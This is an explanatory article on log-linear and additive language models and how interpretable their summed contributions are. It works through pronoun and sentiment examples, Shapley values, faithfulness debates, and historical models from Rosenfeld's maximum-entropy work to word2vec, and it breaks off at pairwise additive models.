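# Log-linear language models and the interpretability of additive representations

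## What is a log-linear model of language?

A log-linear language model predicts the next word of a text by adding up scores. Each word of the preceding text, or each property of it that the designer chose to track, contributes some amount to the score of every candidate, and a fixed formula then converts the total scores into probabilities. Statisticians use the same form under the name of multinomial logistic regression, and in language processing it also goes by the name of maximum entropy model. It interests researchers who want to know why a language model makes the predictions it does, since anyone can look at a sum and read off how much each term put in. Large language models of the usual kind come with no such list of terms. Whether one can have it, by building a model differently or by analysing an ordinary one after training, depends first on what the score is a linear function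 of. (In computer science "log-linear" also describes an algorithm whose running time grows as n log n, a sense that plays no part here.)

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a context, which is a stretch of text split into tokens, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the full list of them is the model's vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, work through the context "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first computes a score for each word, called a logit, which can be any real number. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit, which makes them all positive, and dividing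 each result by the sum, which makes them add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

Training needs no labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. Perplexity, the usual measure of a model's performance, is the exponential of that average, so lower is better. Suppose the text continues with "all the", and the model gives 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the". The two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, their average is 0.54, and the perplexity is about 1.7. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four tokens, including the correct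 one, would have a perplexity of 4. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how many tokens the text contains, so it is hard to use it to compare models that cut text into tokens in very different ways.

A model trained this way learns whatever regularities its training text has. A network trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he", one of the textbook's examples, may come to associate professors with male pronouns only.

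Most large language models today compute their logits with a transformer, a deep network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in *Transformers*. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the network learns during training. The network looks up the embedding of each token in the context and, in the simplest version, adds a second vector for the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer has two main parts.

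The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position j the layer computes a value vector vⱼ. The output at position i is a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with j running from 1 to i.

The weights αᵢⱼ come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. The softmax takes as input a score for how well position j matches position i. This score is the inner product of two further vectors that the layer computes from the text. An inner product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", large weights on "chicken" and "road" would give the vector at "it" some information about both things the pronoun could refer to. A real layer computes several such averages in parallel and combines them with one more matrix.

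The feed-forward step then takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the feed-forward step each add their output to their input vector, and a normalising step before each keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The last layer outputs the hidden state h, which the model uses to make its prediction. An output matrix holds one vector e_y for each token y in the vocabulary, and the logit of y is the inner product e_y · h. The output matrix is often the same as the embedding table.

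### The definition

Collins, in the course note *Log-Linear Models*, gives the definition in a general form. Write x for the context and y for a candidate next token. The designer chooses a set of features f₁(x, y), f₂(x, y) and so on, each of which returns a number, and training finds a weight v₁, v₂, … for each. The probability of y is then proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum:

p(y | x) = exp(Σₖ vₖ fₖ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(Σₖ vₖ fₖ(x, y′)).

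The sum inside the exponential is a logit, and the rest of the formula is the softmax again.

Features are usually yes-or-no properties with the value 1 or 0. In Collins's example, the context is a passage about grammar that ends with "Hence, in any statistical", and the candidate next word is "model". One feature is 1 if the candidate is "model" and the previous word is "statistical". Others pair "model" with the two previous words "any statistical", with a previous word that ends in "ical", or with the presence of "grammatical" anywhere earlier in the text. All eight of his sample features equal 1 here, so in a model with only those features, the score of "model" would be the sum of their eight weights. A person can read each feature in plain English and look up its weight.

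Varied features are useful because most sequences of words appear rarely or never in the training text, as Smith (2017) points out in lecture slides that give the same definition with the few preceding words as input. A model that keeps a separate record for each sequence has almost no evidence about most of them. A feature such as "ends in -ical" lets the model apply what it learns from one context to many others that share the feature.

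The number of features can run into the millions, since a designer will typically create one for every three-word sequence in the training text. But for a given context and candidate word, nearly all features are 0. Collins points out that with features for only single words, pairs and triples, at most three are nonzero. He is concerned with speed of computation, but this also means that a score can be explained by listing at most three numbers, however large the model is.

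The name comes from taking logarithms:

log p(y | x) = Σₖ vₖ fₖ(x, y) − g(x),

where g(x) is the logarithm of the denominator. The first term is linear in the features. The second depends on the scores of all the candidates, but for a given context it has the same value for each of them. So it cancels as soon as one compares two candidates, y and z:

log [p(y | x) / p(z | x)] = Σₖ vₖ (fₖ(x, y) − fₖ(x, z)).

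The log-odds of y against z is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference of their logits. In Collins's made-up example, "model" has a score of 5.6 and "models" has a score of 4.5. The log-odds are 1.1, so "model" is e^1.1, or about three, times as probable as "models". This ratio depends only on the two words' scores, but computing the probability of "model" requires the score of every word in the vocabulary.

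### He, she or they

Pronouns are a convenient test case because people care about the result. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) opens with the prefix "The CEO believes that" and observes that a model's preference for "he" flips when "nurse" replaces "CEO". A much smaller model, with invented numbers, chooses between "he", "she" and "they" after a context in which only two words, "nurse" and "said", affect the choice.

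| | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| contribution of "nurse" | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| contribution of "said" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| logit | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| probability | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

(The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The log-odds of "she" against "he" are 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2, which makes "she" about 3.3 times as probable. Of that 1.2, "nurse" contributes 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and "said" contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The preference for "she" over "he" therefore comes entirely from "nurse", and this is an exact statement about the model. The log-odds of "they" against "he" are −0.3, to which "nurse" contributes 0.1 and "said" contributes −0.4, so "said" decides this comparison even though it had no effect on the first.

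Unlike the logits, the probabilities are not sums of separate contributions from each word. If the context contained neither word, all three logits would be 0 and each pronoun would have a probability of one third. Adding "said" alone raises the probability of "he" to 0.37, a gain of four percentage points. Adding "said" when "nurse" is already present raises it from 0.18 to 0.20, a gain of little more than one point, although the contribution to the logit is 0.5 in both cases. A positive contribution can even accompany a fall in probability. "Nurse" adds 0.2 to the logit for "he", but adding it to a context that already contains "said" lowers the probability of "he" from 0.37 to 0.20, because "nurse" adds much more to the logit for "she". A contribution to a single logit therefore has no meaning by itself, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10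 to all three, for example, would leave every probability unchanged.

The breakdown still holds after one common adjustment. Programs that generate text often divide all logits by a number, the temperature, before applying the softmax, to make the output more or less predictable. At a temperature of 0.5, every contribution doubles. The log-odds of "she" against "he" become 2.4 and the probability of "she" rises to 0.88, but all of the 2.4 still comes from "nurse".

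This toy model is additive in the words of the context, meaning that its score is a sum of terms that each depend on a single word, but not all log-linear models are. Suppose the designer adds a feature for the pair "nurse said", and training gives it a contribution of 0.3 to "she". The log-odds of "she" against "he" are now 1.5, of which 1.2 comes from "nurse" and none from "said". The remaining 0.3 appears only when the two words occur together, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. This part of the score is called an interaction. Collins's feature for "any statistical" is another example. The model with the extra feature is still log-linear and additive in its features, but some of those features are no longer single words.

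### Linear in what?

Collins's definition puts no limit on what a feature may be, so any language model that never gives a token zero probability can be written as log-linear. It needs only one feature, f(x, y) = log p(y | x), with a weight of 1. Exponentiating gives back p(y | x), and the normalizing sum is already 1. Calling a model log-linear is therefore informative only if one also names the quantities in which it is linear, and work on language has used quite different kinds of quantities.

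They can be features of the text, such as Collins's word pairs and suffixes or the two words in the pronoun example. A person can check without running the model whether "nurse" occurs in the context. Whenever it does, it contributes the same three numbers.

They can instead be fixed vectors whose weights depend on the context. Here each token in the vocabulary has a vector c that never changes, and the model adds these vectors up with weights α(x) that a network computes from the whole context. The logit of a candidate y is

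Σⱼ αⱼ(x) (e_y · cⱼ),

with one term for each token j of the context. The Backpack, the architecture that Hewitt and colleagues propose, has this form with several vectors per token; a version of word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, has it with all weights equal. The number e_y · cⱼ is as permanent as a weight in Collins's model. Let it be 0.2, 1.4 and 0.3 for "nurse" and the three pronouns, as before. A context that gives "nurse" a weight of 0.5 halves all three, and the word then pushes the log-odds of "she" against "he" by 0.6 where it used to push them by 1.2. If the weights can never be negative, which is so in a Backpack, no context can make this vector favour "he". Other words would have to outweigh it. The price is that α(x) may be as complicated a function as one likes. Replacing "said" by some other verb could change the weight on "nurse", so interactions between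 words have not gone away; they now sit inside the weights.

In nearly every other neural language model, the logits are linear only in the last hidden state. The log-odds of "she" against "he" are (e_she − e_he) · h, which is a sum with one term for each entry of h, or 512 terms in the original transformer. But the entries are not words and have no labels, and each may depend on every token of the context in any way that the layers below can compute. Jurafsky and Martin describe attention as a weighted sum of vectors, and in the first layer that sum resembles the form with fixed vectors, since each value vector comes from a single token and its position. From the second layer on, attention averages vectors that already mix many tokens and have passed through a feed-forward step that sets some entries to zero. This is why Hewitt and colleagues can count a single layer of attention as a special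 case of their architecture but exclude the full transformer, whose output vectors they describe as "(relatively) unconstrained functions of the entire sequence".

Because the last step is linear, the logits cannot all vary independently when h has 512 numbers and the vocabulary has, say, 50,000 tokens. This limits which probability distributions the model can produce, but it does not help determine whether "nurse" or "said" was responsible for "she".

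## Why is a sum of contributions easier to analyse than a deep network?

In the pronoun example, two subtractions were enough to trace the preference for "she" over "he" to "nurse". A transformer's hidden state can't be read this way. With a sum, an analyst can account for the whole score, predict the effect of a change, study one part before choosing a context, and edit one part without disturbing the rest. Each depends on a condition that is easy to overlook.

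### What an analyst can do with a sum

The contributions add up to the logit with nothing left over. Statisticians call the general form a generalized additive model, which Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D).

Each function takes a single feature and can have any shape. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) gives the usual reason for calling such models transparent, which is that the output is the sum of the functions' values and each value depends on one feature alone, so each value is that feature's contribution. The split is not unique because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, one can add a constant to f₁ and subtract it from f₂ without changing any prediction. The size of a contribution is therefore defined only relative to an agreed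 zero point, such as the rule that an absent word contributes nothing.

Contributions are harder to interpret when features occur together. Suppose that "Burkina" and "Faso" never appear apart in the training text. A model that gives them contributions of 2 and 0 then makes the same predictions on that text as one that gives them 1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues show the effect with simulated data in which the outcome was known to depend directly on three features. When they replaced one of the three with another feature from which it could be calculated almost exactly, the test error of their additive model rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. The contributions in each model describe exactly how that model makes its predictions, but they can't show which features the outcome depends on in the world.

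The sum also shows exactly how changing a term will affect the score. If the other terms and all the weights stay the same, deleting a term lowers the score by the size of that term, and halving the term lowers the score by half as much. Deleting a term inside the model leaves the rest unchanged, but deleting a word from the text may change other terms too. In a model with features for word pairs, removing "any" from "in any statistical" creates the new pair "in statistical", which may have its own weight.

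Context-dependent weights widen the gap between deleting a word's term from the sum and deleting the word itself. Suppose a model takes a weighted sum of fixed word vectors, with weights that sum to 1, as attention weights do. With a weight of 1, "nurse" would add 1.2 to the log-odds of "she" against "he", and "CEO" would add −0.8. With a weight of 0.5 on each word, the log-odds are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Deleting the term for "CEO" leaves 0.6. If the analyst deletes the word itself and runs the model again, "nurse" gets a weight of 1 and the log-odds become 1.2.

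An analyst can inspect a part of the sum without choosing a context if that part does not vary with context. In a generalized additive model, the analyst can plot each function over the range of its feature. For a fixed vector, the analyst can compute its inner product with every row of the output matrix and list the tokens it favours. Hewitt and colleagues read the vectors of a Backpack this way. The list gives the direction of the vector's effect in every context, but the size of the effect depends on the vector's weight in each context.

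Finally, editing one term does not change the others. Hewitt and colleagues want to remove the association between "CEO" and "he" wherever "CEO" occurs, with a single change whose effect they can predict. They write that almost any intervention in a transformer has non-linear effects that depend on the context. An additive model allows a single, predictable change if the edited number belongs to only one term. Editing the output vector for "she", by contrast, would change every word's contribution to "she". Even when an edit changes only one term, the other terms are sure to stay the same only within a single prediction. If the edit leads the model to generate a different token, that token joins the context and adds its own contributions to later predictions.

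### An example with "not good"

When words interact, a word's contribution no longer matches the effect of removing it. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short reviews, with positive scores for praise.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| no words | 0 |
| good | +2.0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| not good | −1.5 |

An additive model that matched the first three rows would give "not good" a score of 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The score in the table is −1.5, so the interaction between the two words is −3.0. Removing "good" lowers the score of the one-word review by 2.0 but raises the score of "not good" from −1.5 to −0.5, so no single number for "good" can predict both changes.

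Many explanation methods nevertheless assign one number to each word. The best known of these numbers are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To compute them, one adds the words one at a time, records how much each word changes the score, and averages over all possible orders. "Good" changes the score by +2.0 if it comes first and by −1.0 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is +0.5. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 if it comes first and by −3.5 if it comes after "good", so its value is −2.0. The two values add up to −1.5, which is the score for the two words together.

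These Shapley values fail to predict how the score changes when a word is removed. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, note that people naturally read such a number as a claim that removing the word would lower the output by that amount. On this reading, removing "good" from "not good" should lower the score by 0.5, but the score rises by 1.0. Removing "not" should raise the score by 2.0, but the score rises by 3.5. The predictions are wrong because the Shapley calculation gives each word half of the interaction (−1.5), which makes the values 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good" and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 for "not". An additive model has no interaction to divide, so its Shapley values, measured from the same zero point, are the model's own terms and correctly predict the effect of removing a word.

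Adding a third term of −3.0 for the pair makes the sum exact again. The forecasts are also exact, provided that the analyst removes every term involving the deleted word. Deleting "good" removes both +2.0 and −3.0, which gives the correct rise of 1.0. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that researchers still regard models with pairwise terms as interpretable because a heat map can display each pair, and it raises the question of when to stop adding higher-order terms. For language, the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, even ignoring order. But leaving interactions out can make predictions worse, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* acknowledges, and it would do so for "not good".

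### What stacked layers do

Interactions in a deep network come from the nonlinear steps between the matrices, such as the step that sets negative numbers to zero. If every layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, the whole stack, however deep, would be equivalent to a single matrix and its output would be a plain sum.

A single unit with one threshold can produce four interactions between words and no separate contributions. For example, a unit might count how many of three particular words are present, subtract 1, and output the result or zero, whichever is larger. One word gives 0, two words give 1, and all three give 2. No word has any effect alone, but each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1. The pair interactions add up to 3, but the output with all three words is 2, so there is also a three-way interaction of −1.

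If a network has one layer of such units, its logits are still sums over the units, and an analyst could study the units one by one. A second nonlinear layer applies new thresholds to combinations of the first layer's outputs, so the effect of each first-layer unit now depends on the outputs of the others. Words that interacted within one unit now also interact with the words feeding other units, and each further layer can combine the results again. The network's form allows every group of two or more tokens to have an interaction of its own, though a trained network need not use them all. There are 1,013 such groups among ten tokens and more than a million among twenty.

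Attention adds interactions of another kind, because its weights sum to 1 and a new token takes weight away from the others. Leemann and colleagues give an example with film reviews. They pass two pieces of text separately and then joined together to a simple linear classifier and to BERT, an early transformer. The linear model's score for the joined text is the sum of the two separate scores, while BERT's is not. (They also prove, for simplified transformers, that attention rules out additive scores in all but trivial cases.)

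### Which kind of transparency?

Whether a sum is more interpretable than a deep network depends on what "interpretable" means, and Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word has no agreed meaning. He distinguishes several properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

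Collins's log-linear model does well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Nobody can hold millions of weights in mind, but calculating any one score takes only a few of them. Lipton allows for such cases by suggesting that simulatability may have two forms, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of a single calculation. The model is decomposable because each feature can be described in plain English. When the features are fixed, training also has a single lowest loss to find, but this is no longer guaranteed if the model has to learn the vectors it adds up.

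The last step of a transformer is linear but not decomposable, because the entries of the hidden state have no labels. Lipton makes a similar complaint about linear models with heavily engineered features. He also warns that weights can mislead even when the features are readable. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the learned weight for "nurse" may change if the designer adds a feature for "nurse said".

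Researchers still use Lipton's scheme, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three properties, but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical path from input to output can be examined. Any network with published weights arguably meets that definition.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask how to tell whether an explanation of a model is correct. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

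Researchers cannot observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so they test for its consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumptions behind these tests. One, which they call the linearity assumption, is that different parts of the input contribute independently. Researchers who accept it can test an explanation by erasure, deleting the words it ranks as most important and checking whether the prediction changes, or deleting the least important ones and checking that it does not. A model that is additive in words satisfies the assumption by construction. The model in the "not good" example violates it, which is why the forecasts from Shapley values were wrong.

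Another of the assumptions is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This seems too strong for additive models. The two models of "Burkina Faso" make the same predictions on every text in which the words occur together, but their contributions differ, and both lists of contributions are correct. The models' predictions would differ on a text containing only "Faso".

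Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a design's "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. Their example is attention weights, which some researchers treated as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because explanations are approximations that lose information, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. A complete list of the terms in a sum is an exception because it loses no information, but it becomes an approximation once someone shortens it to the five largest terms or replaces a vector with a label such as "gender".

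### Building a readable model or explaining an opaque one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions that seriously affect people's lives should use inherently interpretable models. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and if it disagrees with the model in a tenth of them, users cannot know whether the case they are looking at is one of those.

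An explanation can misdescribe a model even if it reproduces the model's predictions. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in the fitted model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may well depend on race only through them. ProPublica's explanation was a sum of contributions whose terms described the fitted model exactly, but they did not necessarily describe how COMPAS calculates its scores.

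Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data. This evidence is strong for tables of records but much weaker for next-word prediction, where the raw input is a string of tokens and the designer has no short list of meaningful features to start from.

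Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. A Backpack's vectors pass this test, but Shapley values fail because changing them does nothing to the model. The weights of an ordinary transformer are also part of the computation, and are excluded only because nobody can interpret them. The test establishes whether an explanation is connected to the model, but someone still has to show that people can understand the components.

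### Do people understand the sums they see?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices using a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model had either two features or eight. All participants saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any differences had to come from how the model was presented.

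Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The most awkward result for advocates of transparency was that participants who could see the coefficients corrected one of the model's errors less than those who could not. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high.

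The researchers suspected information overload. In their fourth experiment they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. Participants also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. The result therefore seems to depend on how and when people see the coefficients. It doesn't contradict Rudin's point about faithfulness, because the coefficients were the true ones, but it undermines the inference that a faithful display leads to better decisions.

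Another difficulty with log-linear models is that the same contribution can change a probability by different amounts, as in the pronoun example. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. The same change in one feature adds 1.61 to each person's log-odds. Alice's risk rises to about 36% and Bob's to about 63%, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold for high risk.

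They then tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. Participants saw the coefficients of two-feature models and some example outputs, and had to predict how a change in the input would affect the output. For comparison, the researchers converted each logistic model into one whose coefficients act directly on the probability, which is cut off at 0 and 1. Participants predicted the direction of the change only slightly better with the converted models, but they predicted its size much better, with a success rate 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). They did not know what kind of model they were seeing, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of guessing the formula. The conversion would not suit a language model, because it turns every probability below about 7% into zero, and at a typical position nearly all of the vocabulary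 is below that level.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain why such experiments cannot measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting would not show how the system reached its answers. An explanation's faithfulness to the model therefore has to be tested separately from its usefulness to people.

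More recent work on additive models tries to simplify the terms themselves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise functions learned by popular methods have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know of the subject. Koike proposes restricting each function to a single smooth hill, which gives accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets. The experiments do not test whether people read the resulting plots more successfully. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) observes that many additive models predict about equally well but look different when plotted, and considers how to choose the one that best serves a particular user. This work all concerns tables with a modest number of columns, whereas a language model's sum may have a term for every token in a long context, and each term affects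 tens of thousands of logits.

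## How far do models get by adding up evidence from words and phrases?

Before neural networks became standard, the usual language model was a table of counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A trigram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the previous two in its training text. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, calls these models surprisingly difficult to improve on, but they ignore everything more than two words back. They also treat "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to" as unrelated contexts, although much the same words are likely to follow both. Rosenfeld wanted to add evidence from the rest of the document and needed a way to combine it with the counts.

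### Maximum entropy models

Suppose the candidate next word is "bank". Counts of word pairs give one estimate of its probability for all contexts that end in "the". Counts over whole documents give another for all contexts in which "loan" has already occurred. Some contexts belong to both groups, and the two estimates will usually disagree. One can average them or choose between them. Rosenfeld instead asks a single model to agree with each of them on average: across the training contexts that end in "the", the mean probability of "bank" must equal the observed share, and the same must hold across the contexts that contain "loan". For a feature f(x, y) of context x and candidate y, the requirement is

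Σₓ p̃(x) Σ_y p(y | x) f(x, y) = Σₓ Σ_y p̃(x, y) f(x, y),

where p̃ stands for relative frequencies in the training text. The right-hand side is how often the feature occurs in the text. The left-hand side is how often it would occur if the model chose the next word in every training context.

Infinitely many models meet such requirements. In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (1996), Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra illustrate how to choose one with a translator who renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. If nothing else is known, any distribution over the five fits the facts, but only the uniform one, which gives each phrase 1/5, adds no assumptions. If the translator is found to pick "dans" or "à" half the time, the most even distribution gives those two 1/4 each and the other three 1/6 each. Entropy measures this evenness, so the principle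 is to choose the model with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints.

The log-linear formula follows from this principle. To maximise entropy under constraints, one attaches a multiplier λₖ to each constraint and sets the derivative with respect to p(y | x) to zero. The entropy term −p log p has the derivative −log p − 1, the constraints contribute Σₖ λₖ fₖ(x, y), and one more multiplier per context makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for log p gives

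log p(y | x) = Σₖ λₖ fₖ(x, y) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the normalising sum. This is Collins's definition again, with the multipliers as weights. Berger and colleagues also show that these weights maximise the likelihood of the training text, so ordinary training on next-word loss leads to the same model.

The derivation helps us interpret the weights. Rosenfeld notes that when the constraints come from simple counts, maximising entropy amounts to assuming that there are no higher-order interactions. If a designer tracks "the" and "loan" separately, their effects on the logit of "bank" therefore add. But the constraints don't always determine the weights, even though they determine the probabilities, as with "Burkina" and "Faso" in the earlier example.

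### Trigger words and what they gained

Rosenfeld's long-range features are trigger pairs. In the pair "loan → bank", an occurrence of "loan" anywhere earlier in the document changes the score of "bank" by a fixed amount. A guessing game at IBM, in which people predicted the next word of a document, gave him evidence that such features would help. In 40% of the cases where people beat a trigram model, the word or a related one had already appeared.

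His vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million ordered pairs. He kept pairs that occurred together in at least nine documents and in which one word carried at least a thousandth of a bit of information about the other. That left 1.4 million, from which he took the best three or six for each word. Many are easy to understand. "Crop", "corn" and "soybean" trigger "harvest", and "Cuban" and "Castro" trigger "Havana". For 68% of words, the best trigger is the word itself.

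The logit of any candidate word is a sum with at most four nonzero terms, although the model has hundreds of thousands of weights. This is because Rosenfeld defined the n-gram features so that only the most specific one applies in any context, and each word has at most three triggers.

He trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. With 5 million words of training text, the trigram model had a perplexity of 173. Adding three triggers per word lowered it to 134, and also adding word sequences that skip the most recent word lowered it to 123. The following table gives perplexities for three sizes of training set. A cache records the words and word pairs already used in the document and raises their probability of occurring again.

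| Model | 1 million words | 5 million words | 38 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 269 | 173 | 105 |
| Trigram with caches | 193 | 133 | 88 |
| Maximum entropy | 203 | 123 | 86 |
| Maximum entropy with trigram and caches | 163 | 108 | 71 |

The 32–39% improvement in Rosenfeld's abstract comes from the last row, a weighted average of the probabilities from several models, which is no longer log-linear. The maximum entropy model alone improves on the trigram by 18–29%, and on the smallest training set it does worse than a trigram with caches. The comparison at 38 million words is unfair to the maximum entropy model, which had a third as many parameters as the trigram. Rosenfeld had to drop rare n-grams to finish the computation, and it still took more than 200 workstation-days.

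The method of combining evidence mattered. Rosenfeld and a colleague had earlier combined triggers with a trigram by averaging probabilities, which lowered perplexity by about 10%. Maximum entropy lowered it by 23%, though Rosenfeld admits that the comparison was not well controlled. In a cleaner test with word pairs at longer distances, averaging lowered perplexity by 2% and maximum entropy by 8%.

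He also tried giving all forms of a word, such as "accuse", "accused" and "accusing", a single trigger weight, because he expected them to behave alike. This lowered perplexity by only 2% with 300,000 words of training text, and made the model very slightly worse with 5 million. He found no satisfactory explanation. Grouping words by hand treats any two as either identical or unrelated, and the designer must know in advance which similarities will help.

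### From readable features to learned vectors

Mnih and Hinton (2007), in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, left the similarities to training. In their log-bilinear model every word has a vector r of 100 numbers, and every position i in the context has a matrix Cᵢ. The logit of a candidate y is

Σᵢ rᵢᵀ Cᵢ r_y + b_y,

where rᵢ is the vector of the context word at position i and b_y is a constant that lets common words start with a higher score. One can read the formula in two ways. The matrices turn the context vectors into a guess at the next word's vector, and the model then favours the words whose vectors match that guess. Equally, each context word adds a fixed number, rᵢᵀ Cᵢ r_y, that depends only on the word, its position and the candidate. "Bilinear" means that this number is linear in each of the two word vectors when the other stays fixed.

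The model still adds up a contribution from each word at its position, so an analyst could list all the contributions in a table. With Mnih and Hinton's vocabulary of 17,964 words and a context of ten, that table would have more than three billion entries. The model can compute them all from fewer than two million parameters because words with similar vectors make similar contributions. This also lets it make sensible predictions for a context that never occurred in the training text, based on similar contexts that did. An analyst can look up how much "loan" adds to the score for "bank", but that number now comes from 100 unlabeled coordinates rather than a feature described in plain English.

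After training on 10 million words of Associated Press news, a log-bilinear model with a five-word context had a perplexity of 124.7, worse than the 116.2 of the best n-gram model. A second experiment used 14 million words, a different test set and a better training schedule. This time the log-bilinear model reached 117.0 with five words of context and 107.8 with ten, while the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 123.2 and gained nothing from longer contexts. Averaging the ten-word model with an n-gram model lowered perplexity to 92.1, so the n-gram counts still held information that the vectors had missed.

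Word2vec simplified the sum further. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, argued that a simpler model could make up for some loss of precision by training on far more text. They took a small neural language model and removed its nonlinear hidden layer. Their "continuous bag of words" averages the vectors cⱼ of N surrounding words, so that, with an ordinary softmax, the logit of y would be

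(1/N) Σⱼ e_y · cⱼ.

There are no position matrices, so the order of the words has no effect. (To save time, the original program replaced the softmax with a binary tree of the vocabulary and made a sequence of two-way choices. Contributions then add up exactly within each choice, but no longer in the log-odds between two arbitrary words.)

This model is also not meant for generating text. It worked best with four words on each side of the gap, and a program writing from left to right does not yet have the words after the gap. Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". With the same training data and vector size, the continuous bag of words got 64% of grammatical analogies right, against 53% for a neural model that kept its hidden layer. On analogies of meaning, the two scored almost the same, at 24%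 and 23%. The sum was thus good enough for learning useful vectors, but the test did not measure how well it predicts text.

### Phrase weights from a large model

Statisticians have taken a different route to more flexible sums by making each term a more complicated function. The pairwise extension of the generalized additive model adds functions of two features to the separate terms:

F(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ,ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

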